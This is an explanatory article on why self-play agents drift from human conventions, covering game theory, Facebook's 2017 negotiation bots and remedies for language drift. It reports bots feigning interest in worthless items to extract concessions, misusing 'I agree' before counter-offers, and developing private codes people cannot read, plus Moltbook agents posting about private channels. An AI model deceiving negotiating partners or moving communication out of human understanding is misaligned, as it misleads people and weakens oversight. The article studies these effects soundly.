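# Self-play and drift from human conventions in negotiation and coordination agents

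## What is self-play, and why can it fail with people?

In self-play, a computer program learns a game, or any other task for several parties, by playing with or against copies of itself. Programs trained this way have reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and poker. In cooperative tasks, such as a team card game or a negotiation in English, self-play tends to produce programs that do very well with their own copies but poorly with people, because the copies have settled on habits that people do not share. Researchers have studied this drift most closely in Facebook's 2017 negotiation bots, the card game Hanabi, the cooking game Overcooked and the board game Diplomacy. To correct it, some researchers think a program must learn from records of human behaviour or from practice with people, while others think better simulated training is enough.

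### Learning from reward

An agent is a program that observes a situation and acts in it. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action or message from what it has observed. In most of the systems discussed here, the policy is a neural network, whose numerical weights determine how probable each action is in each situation. Reinforcement learning adjusts those weights by trial and error, without reference to how people play. The designer defines a reward, a number the agent receives for what happens in the game, such as one point for a win or twenty for each soup served. After each batch of games, an algorithm changes the weights so that the actions that led to more reward become more probable.

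In self-play, an agent learns a two-player game by playing both sides. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a long survey of the field, describes the usual arrangement for a symmetric game, in which a single policy chooses the moves for both players. For the second player's moves, the program swaps the two players' positions in the description of the game, so the policy always sees the game as the first player. The opponent therefore improves exactly as fast as the learner, and practice never becomes too easy.

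If this process settles, it settles at a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. If a player could gain, the learning algorithm would keep changing that player's policy. John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one such equilibrium, provided that players may choose at random.

### Why self-play suffices in chess and poker

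Chess and two-player poker are two-player zero-sum games: one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Write J(π₁, π₂) for the average reward of the first player when the first follows policy π₁ and the second follows π₂. Now suppose that self-play has reached an equilibrium in which both sides follow π\*. By definition the opponent cannot gain by switching to some other policy π′. Since whatever the opponent fails to gain the agent fails to lose, no switch can hurt the agent:

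J(π\*, π′) ≥ J(π\*, π\*) for every π′.

In a balanced game, where neither side starts with an advantage, the right-hand side is zero, so the agent does not lose on average to anybody, including people it has never played. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that self-play can solve any finite game of this kind, given enough computing power and a large enough model.

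Two-player zero-sum games are also convenient because all their equilibria give a player the same payoff and are interchangeable. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains that an equilibrium policy from one training run remains an equilibrium policy when it is paired with one from another run, so it does not matter which one training finds. Both properties fail once a third player joins, even if the payoffs still sum to zero. This is one reason Diplomacy, with its seven players, is a harder case than chess.

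The guarantee applies to the equilibrium, which a careless algorithm may never reach. In Matching Pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One player wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random. *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020) reports that training against the latest version of the agent oscillates in this game, as each side keeps adjusting to what the other has just stopped doing. Often the average of all the policies from training converges while the latest policy does not. In one example that Garrido-Merchán computes, the policy's distance from equilibrium rose from 0.036 to 1.202 over two thousand training steps, while the average score stayed at zero. We may therefore learn very little about an agent from its score against itself. Designers can fix the failure to converge by averaging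 policies or choosing a different learning rule.

### When the players need each other

In a common-payoff game all players receive the same reward. Run the previous argument again. At equilibrium the partner still cannot gain by deviating, but now the partner's gain is the agent's gain, and the inequality turns round:

J(π\*, π′) ≤ J(π\*, π\*) for every π′.

In negotiation and coordination, an agent's self-play score is the most it can expect with a different partner, and nothing limits how much worse it may do, whereas in chess that score was the least it could expect against a different opponent.

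*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the contrast between competition and cooperation with two small game trees. In each tree, the agent goes left or right, the person replies by going left or right, and the game ends with a payoff to the agent. The agent assumes that the person will reply as well as possible. In the competitive tree, the person wants the agent's payoff to be low. The agent goes right because that is the safer branch, worth 3 if the person replies well. The person makes a mistake, and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative tree, the person and the agent both want the payoff to be high. The agent goes left, expecting 8, but the person makes a mistake and both of them get 1, the worst result in the tree.

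The agent could have avoided part of that loss if it had known how this person tends to reply. It could then have gone right, where every outcome pays at least 1. The loss came from both the mistake and the agent's assumption of a perfect partner.

However, self-play agents have done well in mixed teams with people in the video games Dota 2 and Capture the Flag. Carroll and colleagues replied that those teams may have succeeded through the agents' individual skill, with little coordination. This conjecture is reasonable, and it explains why researchers looked for games in which no player can succeed alone.

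### Two objectives

Self-play can fail even without a mistake. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten identical levers without consulting each other. They score one point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. There are ten perfect ways to play, one per lever, and each is an equilibrium.

Write π_H for the policy that a human player follows. Training by self-play and training for people then have different aims:

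- self-play: choose π to maximise J(π, π)
- play with a person: choose π to maximise J(π, π_H)

In self-play, the learner's policy plays both sides, so training can raise the score by changing both at once until they fit each other. When the partner is a person, training can change only the learner's side.

Suppose that the person always pulls the seventh of ten levers, and that the agent begins by pulling levers at random. It scores 0.1 on average, both with its copy and with the person. Self-play then trains the agent to always pull the same lever, which raises its score with its copy to 1. If that lever is the seventh, its score with the person also rises to 1. If it is any of the other nine, its score with the person falls to 0. If self-play is equally likely to settle on each lever, the score with the person falls in nine out of ten training runs on average, and the average score across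 runs stays at 0.1.

Self-play can fail with people even when one equilibrium is better than the rest, not only when equilibria are tied. Garrido-Merchán shows this with a two-action game. If both players choose action 0, they score 0. If both choose action 1, they score some large amount K. If they differ, they lose P. Both matching pairs are equilibria because neither player gains by switching alone. Self-play may get stuck at the worse one, which is a known weakness. But even if it finds the better one, the agent with the optimal policy loses P in every round when paired with a person who always chooses 0, while a mediocre agent that also chose 0 would lose nothing.

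Negotiation and Diplomacy are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly overlap. In the textbook example, two people want to spend an evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other prefers football. Meeting at either event is worth 2 points to the person who prefers it and 1 to the other, and missing each other is worth nothing to either. If an agent whose training run settled on the opera is paired with one whose run settled on football, both follow equilibrium policies and both get 0. Randomising helps little. At the equilibrium in which each player randomises, they miss each other five times in nine and average two thirds of a point each, which is less than the 1 point a player gets from always meeting at the event they like less.

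Free conversation allows far more possible conventions, since almost any string of words could carry almost any meaning. According to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), an agent that learned to communicate by self-play from scratch would "almost certainly not converge to using English". Bakhtin and colleagues add that in games with cooperation, self-play does not guarantee good performance with people, even with infinite computing power. This is because the training objective does not include human habits.

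### Conventions, and how to test for them

A convention is a way of acting or speaking that works because all parties expect it, though another would have worked as well. In the philosopher David Lewis's classic 1969 account, a convention is a regularity in how a group behaves in a recurring situation. Everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform as long as the others do. There must also be an alternative regularity that would have served if everyone had followed it instead. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) calls this arguably still the received view in philosophy and gives greetings as an example. Some groups shake hands, some bow, and some kiss on the cheek, and any of these will do as long as the group settles on one.

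Philosophers have disputed nearly every clause of the definition, including the one on arbitrariness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), Mandy Simons, Kevin Zollman and Cailin O'Connor hold that arbitrariness comes in degrees, depending for instance on how likely a solution was to emerge. If they are right, agents trained in simulation could plausibly rediscover human conventions that almost any group of learners would reach, but not highly arbitrary ones, such as English speakers calling a ball "ball".

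The simplest test for private conventions is cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. If two agents each score 1 with their own copies and 0 with each other, they have learned incompatible conventions, which averaging their training scores would not reveal. As Garrido-Merchán puts it, the score measures the pair and not the policy. Success in cross-play is weaker evidence than failure, because all the runs of one algorithm may lean towards the same convention, and it may be one that no person uses.

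Zero-shot coordination is cooperation with a partner the agent never met in training, with no chance to agree on conventions first. Hu and colleagues, who framed the problem this way, assumed that the partner had also prepared to play with strangers and that the two had no shared labels for their actions. Neither assumption holds for people, who do not train for the game and who bring shared labels to it. Two friends who lose each other in New York have some hope of meeting, because each can guess which landmark the other will think of. Economists call such a landmark a focal point. Self-play from scratch cannot find focal points because they are not part of the game's rules.

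To train or test against π_H, researchers need a stand-in for the person, since no volunteer will play millions of practice games. They usually make one by behaviour cloning, which means recording people at play and using supervised learning to train a model to predict the action a person took in each situation. The model is called a human proxy when it stands in for a person in training or testing. Carroll and colleagues trained one cloned model as a practice partner and a second, on different recordings, for testing. Cloning is limited because the model learns only from the recorded situations and then stays fixed, while people adapt to their partner during play. The notation J(π, π_H) leaves out this adaptation because it treats the person as a policy that does not change.

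### Three causes of failure

An agent may score well with a copy of itself but badly with a person because their conventions are incompatible, because the person's actions lead to situations the agent never encountered in training, or because people make errors. These causes often occur together, but they need different remedies.

Two flawless players can still fail together if their conventions are incompatible. Carroll and colleagues cite Hanabi agents that learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was playable. The code works perfectly between copies of the agent, but no person would understand it at once. To prevent this kind of failure, the designer must either teach the agent the human convention or keep it from relying on codes that a stranger could not work out.

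Self-play agents can fail with people because their training doesn't cover the situations they meet, a problem machine-learning researchers call distributional shift. A self-play agent practises only in the situations its own policy leads to, and these become fewer as the policy settles. A person soon leads it into others, where reward has never corrected its behaviour and its network may produce almost anything. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, describe self-play agents as overfitted to their training partners. If coverage is the main problem, training with a sufficiently varied set of simulated partners might solve it without any human data. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely for their own results, because agents trained with a population of other agents also failed with the human proxy, but they conceded that training across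 a wide enough set of situations might recover most of the loss.

Human error is different because it lowers the best score any partner could reach. Even an agent that predicted every mistake a person makes could not make that person play perfectly, so the self-play score is the wrong standard for judging the agent. The fair standard is the maximum of J(π, π_H) over all policies π, and only the shortfall from that maximum counts against the agent. Researchers can estimate the maximum by training an agent directly with the human proxy model they will use for testing. Cross-play also helps, because human error cannot explain why agents from two separate runs fail with each other.

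## What happened to Facebook's negotiation bots in 2017?

In June 2017, Facebook's AI research laboratory published an experiment in which chatbots learned to bargain in English. The researchers first trained the bots to imitate thousands of conversations between people, so the bots did not have to invent a way of communicating. But when two bots practised on each other for reward, they drifted away from English. The researchers changed the training so that the bots kept to English, though newspapers later wrongly reported that Facebook had shut the bots down in alarm. The researchers had less success with the bargaining, which worked far better on a simulated partner than on people.

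### The game and the imitation model

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) used a game in which two players see the same five to seven objects, a mix of books, hats and balls, and must agree through typed messages on who gets what. Each player has private point values for the objects, and the whole pile is worth 10 points to each of them. Every object is worth something to at least one player, and some are worth something to both, so the players cannot both score 10.

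In one game, a bot and a person had to divide a book, a hat and three balls. The book was worth 6 points to the bot, the hat 4 and the balls nothing. The book was worth 3 points to the person, the hat 1 and each ball 2. They agreed that the bot would take the book and the hat and the person would take the balls, which gave the bot 10 points and the person 6.

When one player declares a deal, both players separately record the division they think they agreed on. If the records differ, both score 0. Players may give up after ten turns, but then both also score 0. A player who cares only about points should therefore prefer even a poor deal to none.

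The researchers hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, to play the game with each other. They paid 15 cents per conversation, with a 5-cent bonus for a perfect score, and collected 5,808 dialogues. The conversations averaged 6.6 turns of 7.6 words each. The two people agreed on a deal in 80.1% of them, and the average score was 6.0.

Lewis and colleagues then trained a neural network on these dialogues by behaviour cloning. The network received one player's situation as six numbers, the count and value of each type of object, and learned to predict the conversation word by word. Because it learned to predict both players' words, it could later simulate whole conversations. Another part of the network predicted the division of the objects from the finished dialogue. The model generated messages by sampling one likely word after another.

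The imitation model wrote fluent English but bargained badly. Lewis's slides for a talk on the project, *Deal of No Deal?*, illustrate the problem with a partner who says "I'll take everything" and a model that replies "Sounds good to me!" The model had learned what people tend to write in such conversations, but its training had never rewarded good deals.

### Training for reward

To make the bots bargain harder, the researchers let the model practise with another copy and adjusted it by reinforcement learning. After each simulated conversation, every word the learning agent had written received a credit:

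credit = γ^(T − t) × (r − μ)

Here r is the agent's score in the conversation, μ is its average score so far, T is the length of the conversation, t is the position of the word, and γ is 0.95. The algorithm then makes words with positive credit more probable in that situation and words with negative credit less probable. Suppose the average so far is 5.5 and the agent scores 8. The last word gets a credit of 2.5, and a word ten places earlier gets about 1.5. If the conversation ends without a deal, the agent scores 0 and the last word gets −5.5.

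This rule doesn't take into account whether the messages are good English. If a conversation ends well, the update makes everything the agent wrote more probable, including any clumsy sentences. When the partner is learning too, it can adjust to the new wording, so the pair may keep making deals while their messages become less and less like English. Lewis and colleagues report that updating both agents "led to divergence from human language".

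The researchers trained only one agent and kept its partner fixed as the original imitation model. After every four reinforcement updates, they gave the learning agent one supervised update, again training it to predict the words in the human dialogues. Training ran for 4,086 simulated conversations.

In the notation used earlier, freezing the partner changes the agent's objective from J(π, π), which two agents maximise when they learn together, to J(π, π_proxy), where π_proxy is the imitation model standing in for a human. The agent gains nothing from a private code that the proxy cannot follow. But the proxy is a neural network and will produce some reply to any string of words, so the agent might still stumble on nonsense that makes the proxy give in. The supervised updates guard against this by pulling the agent's wording back towards the recordings.

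The researchers also gave some bots a planning method they called dialogue rollouts. Before each message, the bot drafts ten candidates. For each candidate, it simulates the rest of the conversation five times, with the model writing both sides, and calculates the final score. It sends the candidate with the highest average score. The average gives less weight to endings in which the two players would probably record different divisions.

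Rollouts need no further training, and they help correct a problem with imitation, which encourages bots to accept offers even when a counter-offer may be worth more points. Acceptance is usually the more probable message because there are fewer ways to agree than to propose something new.

### Results against the model and against people

The researchers tested four bots on piles and values that did not appear in training: the imitation model alone, with reinforcement learning, with rollouts, and with both. Each bot bargained with the imitation model and with Mechanical Turk workers. The researchers told the workers that their partners were people, and few seemed to notice that they weren't. The table gives the results from Lewis and colleagues, with each bot's average score listed before its partner's.

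| Bot | Score with imitation model | Deals with imitation model | Score with people, failed deals counted as 0 | Score with people, agreed deals only | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 to 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 to 5.8 | 6.2 to 7.6 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 to 5.0 | 6.4 to 7.5 | 67.3% |
| Rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 to 5.4 | 7.1 to 7.4 | 72.1% |
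| Reinforcement learning and rollouts | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 to 4.2 | 8.0 to 7.1 | 57.2% |

Both methods worked very well against the imitation model. The bot that used both scored 8.3 points and closed a deal in 94.4% of conversations. People bargaining with each other scored 6.0 points and closed a deal in 80.1%, so Lewis and colleagues concluded that maximising reward can outperform imitating people. But this comparison favours the bot, because its partner was a model that gives in easily, while the people bargained with each other.

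The paper also claims that bots trained by reinforcement learning "outperform their supervised counterparts in negotiations with humans". But the training was meant to raise the average score with failed deals counted, and on that measure the reinforcement bot did worse with people than the imitation model, averaging 4.3 points against 4.7. Adding reinforcement learning to the rollout bot also lowered its score, from 5.2 to 4.6.

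The claim holds if we count only the conversations that ended in a deal, where reinforcement learning raised the average score from 6.2 to 6.4 without rollouts and from 7.1 to 8.0 with them. But this measure leaves out failed negotiations, so a bot can score well by driving away every partner who resists. The bot that used both methods averaged 8.0 points per deal but made a deal only 57.2% of the time, so it averaged about 4.6 points over all conversations if failed negotiations count as zero.

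The claim also holds for the margin between the bot and its human partner, which Lewis charts in his slides. The imitation model finished 1.1 points behind people, the reinforcement bot 0.7 behind, and the bot with both methods 0.4 ahead. However, the reinforcement bot narrowed the margin because its partners' scores fell more than its own. It scored 0.4 points less than the imitation model, and its partners scored 0.8 less than the imitation model's partners. A margin suits a zero-sum game, but in this game both sides can lose. The bot and the person together averaged 10.5 points with the imitation model, 9.3 with the reinforcement bot, and 8.8 with the bot that had both methods.

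The case for using rollouts alone is stronger. The bot that did this scored higher with people than the imitation model on every measure of points, and it made only slightly fewer deals. Of its deals with people, 78.3% were Pareto optimal, compared with 66.2% for the imitation model. A deal is Pareto optimal if neither side could have scored more without the other scoring less.

The published table gives no margins of error, so the gap between 4.3 and 4.7 may be due to chance. The experiment gives no evidence that reinforcement learning raised the bots' average score with people. The fall in agreements is much larger and less likely to be due to chance.

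Facebook's announcement was more favourable. It said that the best agent, which used both methods, matched human negotiators and got better deals about as often as worse ones. It also said that people sometimes walk away, while the model negotiates until it succeeds. In the table, however, the same agent and its human partners failed to reach a deal in 43% of their conversations.

### Fluent English, fitted to the wrong partner

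Agreement rates show most clearly that the bots had become better at bargaining with one particular partner, the imitation model. With that model, each method raised the share of conversations that ended in a deal, and the two together raised it from 87.9% to 94.4%. With people, the same methods lowered it from 76.5% to 57.2%. If the bots had become better or worse at bargaining in general, both rates should have moved in the same direction.

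Their English changed much less. Lewis and colleagues measured it by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the words people wrote. A perplexity of 5 means the average uncertainty about the next word equals that of a choice among five equally likely words. On the test dialogues, the imitation model had a perplexity of 5.47 and the reinforcement bot 5.86, a rise of about 7%.

The researchers also ranked 2,083 human-written messages by the probability each bot assigned them, and noted the position of the message a person had actually sent. The average position was nearly the same for the imitation model (522) and the reinforcement bot (518). Yet the reinforcement bot made deals with people 9 percentage points less often, a difference these tests of human-like language did not detect.

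With rollouts, the average position was much worse, at 844. The rollout bot chose among messages drafted by the imitation model, so its English was no worse, but it differed from people in which message it chose to send. Lewis and colleagues caution that a departure from human language may reflect different strategic decisions and need not mean lower quality.

Bots trained for reward, or planning for it, often rephrased the same demand turn after turn, and this was the most common poor tactic. In one conversation in Lewis's slides, the bot wrote "I will take the balls and hat" four times. The person protested, "Are you reading what I am saying?", and then refused a deal. Each of the bot's messages was correct English and, on its own, a reasonable opening offer.

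Repetition works against a partner that eventually gives in. The imitation model was such a partner, since two copies of it failed to agree in 12% of conversations, compared with 20% for two people. People often chose to score 0 points rather than give in to someone who would not compromise. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated partner did not capture this well. The rollouts had the same weakness, because the bot also used the imitation model to predict the person's replies.

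The bots also used ordinary English phrases in ways that broke the conventions of bargaining. Some messages began with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. Lewis and colleagues suggest this happened because, in the human dialogues, messages that begin with "I agree" usually come at the end, and the partner rarely goes on bargaining after them. A bot that learns from a model of those dialogues can therefore raise its expected score by attaching the phrase to a new demand.

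Some of the new behaviour did work on people. In one conversation, two hats were worth 5 points each to the bot, and the four books and the ball were worth nothing to it. The bot offered the ball in return for everything else. When the person refused, it gave up the books as though this were a concession, and got both hats for the full 10 points. The person still scored 6. Pretending to want something you don't value is a familiar human tactic, though Lewis and colleagues note that the people in their recordings were generally honest.

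Later work on negotiation describes the same problem. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018), which reused the game, reports that training dialogue agents directly on reward often produces ungrammatical or repetitive messages. *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* (2017) attributes the problem to mixing form and meaning in one model, so that an update rewarding a good offer also alters the wording. Both papers separate deciding what to propose from choosing the words. That protects the English, but a bot may still learn the wrong strategy if it practises with a partner that yields too easily.

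The researchers could have avoided the proxy by letting the agent practise with people, an option they mention. The practice run had 4,086 conversations, fewer than the human dialogues they had already bought, and at 15 to 20 cents each it would have cost roughly 600 to 800 dollars in wages. Lewis describes the training as sensitive to its settings, so the researchers would have needed many runs to tune it, which would have raised the cost. Even so, practising with people was feasible in a game this small.

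### Alice and Bob

The garbled messages that made the experiment famous came from the early runs, in which both agents were learning and were rewarded only for the deal. The paper describes these runs in one sentence. Facebook gave journalists a sample, which appeared on 20 June in Nextgov's *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017), reprinted from *The Atlantic*. A bot named Bob writes "i can i i everything else", and another named Alice answers "balls have zero to me to me to me", repeating "to me" several more times. They continue in this way for ten messages, and Alice's position hardly changes.

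A Facebook spokesperson told the magazine that conversations like this one sometimes still ended in a deal. In other runs, after the researchers had adjusted the model, the bots remained understandable to people but developed bad negotiating strategies. The article mentioned both the broken English and the poor bargaining, but the headlines were about the broken English.

It is unclear whether the exchange was a language. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, explained the principle with an invented example in which saying "the" five times means wanting five copies of an item. Lewis told the fact-checking site Snopes that the bots had "in some sense" a simple language. In the Language Log post *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017), the linguist Mark Liberman accepted that people could reasonably call it a language, as they do machine code, but doubted that the system had the word,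 phrase and sentence structure of a human language.

The deals are weak evidence that the bots shared a code. A pile of two books, a hat and three balls can be divided in only 24 ways, and two bots that had settled on a fixed habit, such as Bob always taking the balls, would often agree whatever they wrote. The reward did not favour short messages, and strings of repeated words are not short, which counts against the several accounts that describe the messages as an efficient shorthand. The simplest explanation for the messages is the one Batra gave at the time, that there was no reward for sticking to English.

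The Indian fact-checking site BOOM traced how the story changed as other outlets retold it. Facebook published its post on 14 June. On 14 July the design site Co.Design ran an article asking whether people should stop AI from inventing languages they cannot understand. The next day Elon Musk called AI a fundamental risk to human civilisation, and later that month he and Mark Zuckerberg argued publicly about it. Between 30 July and 1 August, news outlets in several countries reported that Facebook had shut the system down because its bots had begun to speak their own language. Most Indian outlets had taken the story from a news agency. The agency cited the website Tech Times, which linked to another website, Inquisitr.

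By then, news reports implied an emergency. According to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?*, the British newspaper *The Sun* asked "Are machines taking over?" and an Australian television channel reported an "artificial intelligence emergency". Gizmodo quotes one site as saying that Facebook's engineers panicked and pulled the plug.

The researchers had stopped the runs that produced the garbled messages because they wanted bots that could talk to people. "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down," Lewis told Snopes. In eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*, a Facebook spokesperson said the researchers had not set out to study a private language. The June post had already described the frozen partner and the supervised training that kept the bots to English, which also rules out an emergency at the end of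 July.

Batra responded on his Facebook page, calling the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" (Business Standard, *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible*, 2017). He explained that agents often find unintuitive ways to maximise reward. He wrote that changing the parameters of an experiment was not the same as shutting down AI, because if it were, every AI researcher would be shutting down AI whenever they stopped a job on a machine.

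Some of the more careful accounts also contained errors. The Register wrote that the researchers had found and fixed a software bug, and Co.Design called the missing reward for English a programming mistake. But the program did what its reward specified, and the researchers changed the training because that reward left out something they wanted. Co.Design also wrongly described the system as a generative adversarial network, a method in which one network learns to tell another's output from real data.

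The story returned in February 2026, when agents on Moltbook, a social network for bots, posted about wanting private channels. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, points out that the 2017 bots drifted from English because reinforcement learning was changing them as they talked, while the Moltbook agents were finished language models that were not learning from their conversations. The Moltbook agents were probably repeating the kinds of things people write about robots. Batra told Kahn that the text they learned from no doubt included coverage of his experiment.

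## Why does language drift under self-play, and what prevents it?

Facebook's researchers kept their bots speaking English by freezing one partner and mixing in training updates on human dialogues. Between 2018 and 2021, several groups worked out why drift happens and tried other remedies. All of them used neural networks far smaller than the language models behind today's chatbots.

### Why reward cannot fix the meaning of words

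Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, analyse a simple game. A speaker sees either a triangle or a square and can send only "push red" or "push blue". A listener, who cannot see the shape, then presses a red or a blue button. Both agents score 1 if the listener presses red for a triangle or blue for a square, and 0 otherwise.

| Players | Shape | Message | Button | Score |
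|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents using English | triangle | "push red" | red | 1 |
| | square | "push blue" | blue | 1 |
| Two agents that have both swapped the messages | triangle | "push blue" | red | 1 |
| | square | "push red" | blue | 1 |
| A speaker that has swapped them, and a person | triangle | "push blue" | blue | 0 |
| | square | "push red" | red | 0 |

The swapped pair plays perfectly, and its speaker fails every time with a person. We can see why from the formula for the average score. Write S(m | o) for the probability that the speaker sends message m when it sees shape o, L(a | m) for the probability that the listener then takes action a, and p(o) for the probability of the shape:

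average score = Σ p(o) × S(m | o) × L(a | m) × R(o, a)

The sum runs over all shapes, messages and actions. The reward R depends on the shape and the button but not on the message. If both agents swap the meanings of the two messages, the sum contains the same terms in a different order, so the total stays the same. If the listener is a person, L still follows the messages' English meanings and only S changes, so the total falls.

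As with the ten levers, two agents earn the same reward with any vocabulary, as long as they both use the same one. Ten words can be assigned to ten meanings in 3,628,800 ways, and people know only one of them.

This explains why nothing prevents drift, but not why agents that start with English leave it. One reason is that two learners adjust to each other's mistakes. Suppose the listener reads the messages as English with probability 0.6, while the speaker uses them correctly with probability only 0.3. The listener gains by reversing its reading, because the speaker is usually wrong, while the speaker gains by using English more, because the listener is usually right. But the speaker's probability is further from 0.5 than the listener's, so the listener changes faster, and both end up with the swapped code. Jacob and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the two probabilities add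 up to less than 1.

The reward may also favour a wrong meaning for a word. In a strategy game that Jacob and colleagues used, spearmen were slightly stronger than swordsmen. An agent that misread "swordman" as "spearman" therefore did unexpectedly well, which probably explains why "swordman" lost its meaning faster than the names of other units.

### Grammar, word meaning and use

Agents may lose the grammar of a language or the meanings of its words, or they may use ordinary sentences in a way that only they understand. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, studied all three kinds of drift in a game with cartoon scenes. The speaker sees two scenes and describes one, and the listener has to pick it out. Most of the speakers learned from human-written captions and also trained for reward alongside a listener that was still learning.

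Structural drift, or loss of grammar, is the easiest kind of drift to notice. One speaker described a camping scene as "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. Researchers can detect this automatically by using a separate language model to measure how probable the sentence is.

In semantic drift, the sentence may be grammatical but its words have changed meaning. Another speaker wrote "the tent is in the tree", apparently using "tree" for the ground. To detect this, the researchers used a model that estimates how probable the sentence is given the picture.

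Pragmatic drift can occur even when a sentence is fluent and true. One speaker described its scene with "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes, so a person could only guess which one was meant. The agent listener chose correctly, presumably because the two agents had come to use the sentence for something more specific, such as a yellow hat or a darker picture.

To isolate this effect, Lazaridou and colleagues let a speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the scene. When reward training changed how the speaker chose captions but left both agents' vision networks fixed, human listeners picked the right scene 92% of the time and the agent listener 88%. When training could also change both vision networks, the agent listener rose to 96% and human listeners fell to 88%. Every caption was still correct English, so no check of the text could have revealed the problem.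 Researchers have to test their agents with people to rule out pragmatic drift, and few of the remedies below were tested this way.

### Returning to good examples

In *On the Interaction between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020) use the term supervised self-play for training that combines reward updates with human examples, as Facebook's did. They asked whether self-play or learning from human examples should come first. Some researchers at the time let agents invent a code from scratch and hoped to translate it into human language later.

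In one simple experiment, a speaker names one of ten objects with one of ten words, and the agents are taught the correct names of only four objects. Agents that learned these names before self-play for reward kept them and gave each of the other objects its own word. Agents that began with self-play invented a complete code of their own. When they later learned the four correct names, they changed their words for those objects but not for the others, so some objects ended up with two words.

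The reward favours any code with a separate word for each object, and the human examples determine which word belongs to which object. But the relabelling argument still applies to the six objects without examples, because the agents could assign the remaining words to them in 720 ways and earn the same reward. Only one of these assignments is correct. Self-play can fill such gaps correctly only if the examples reveal a pattern the agents can extend.

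Lowe and colleagues also used a harder game in which the listener picks the described photograph out of ten, with human-written captions as the target language. Again the agents did best when they learned from all the captions before any self-play. Switching once from captions to self-play worked much worse than alternating between them. When the agents alternated, accuracy on the human captions usually fell after each round of self-play, then recovered in the next round of supervision and ended higher overall. Freezing the speaker during self-play helped slightly. The tests used recorded captions rather than live human partners.

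This approach needs human examples throughout training. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, used them only at the start. After an agent has learned from human text, their method repeats these steps:

1. Copy the current agent, called the student, to make a teacher.
2. Train the teacher with a partner for reward, for a limited number of steps.
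3. Have the teacher write messages for many situations.
4. Train the student to imitate those messages, again for a limited number of steps.
5. Let the student's partner adjust to the student, and start again.

The idea comes from research on how languages pass from one generation to the next. A learner who hears a limited sample picks up the regular patterns and misses many of the oddities. The student should therefore learn what the teacher has learned about the task without picking up most of its garbled phrases.

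Lu and colleagues tested this in a translation game. One agent translates French picture captions into English, and another translates that English into German. The reward depends only on the German, so the English can drift. They measured both translations with BLEU, which scores how closely a translation matches a human one from 0 to 100. Before the agents trained together, the English scored 29.4 and the German 15.7.

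Ordinary training for reward raised the German score by 11.3 points but lowered the English score by 10.2. Freezing the English translator protected the English but raised the German score by only 5.3. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 and kept the English score at its starting level. The results of supervised self-play depended on the weight given to the human text. A low weight raised the German score by 11.8, but the English drifted. Higher weights stopped the drift and gave English scores as much as 1.2 points above that of seeded iterated learning, but German scores were 0.9 to 3.6 points lower.

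Imitation does seem to protect the English. After most rounds, a separate language model assigned the student's English a higher probability than the teacher's, and when the researchers stopped the procedure early, the English soon began to drift. But imitation should remove irregular errors more easily than a consistent swap of two words, which is as easy to copy as correct usage. The results are compatible with this, since the fluency measure improved by 11% while the score on the test of meaning, in which a program had to match the English to the right picture, only held steady.

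*Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by the same group, found weaknesses in both methods. With supervised self-play, the English score collapsed after about 150,000 training steps, and giving the human text more weight only delayed this. When the score collapsed, the updates for reward and the updates on human text began pushing the network's weights in opposite directions. The researchers suspect the cause was a mismatch between the human text, which came from a general translation collection, and the picture captions in the game. Seeded iterated learning did not collapse, but its agents became worse at predicting real human translations.

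The combined method adds human text to the teacher's training, while the student still learns only by imitating the teacher. It avoided the collapse and ended with the highest English score. It predicted human translations better than seeded iterated learning, though not as well as supervised self-play. The experiments compared the agents' English with human translations and did not test whether people could work with the agents.

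### One listener for several tasks

Jacob and colleagues tried to prevent drift by having the listener work with several speakers, each with a different task. In the button game, for example, a second speaker could play by the opposite rule, so that a triangle calls for blue and a square for red. If both speakers start out sending "push red" for a triangle and "push blue" for a square only 30% of the time, the first speaker is usually wrong, which pushes the listener away from English. The second speaker is right 70% of the time, which pushes the listener back by the same amount. The listener stays where it is while each speaker learns how the listener reads the messages. Once the speakers have learned this, their messages strengthen that reading.

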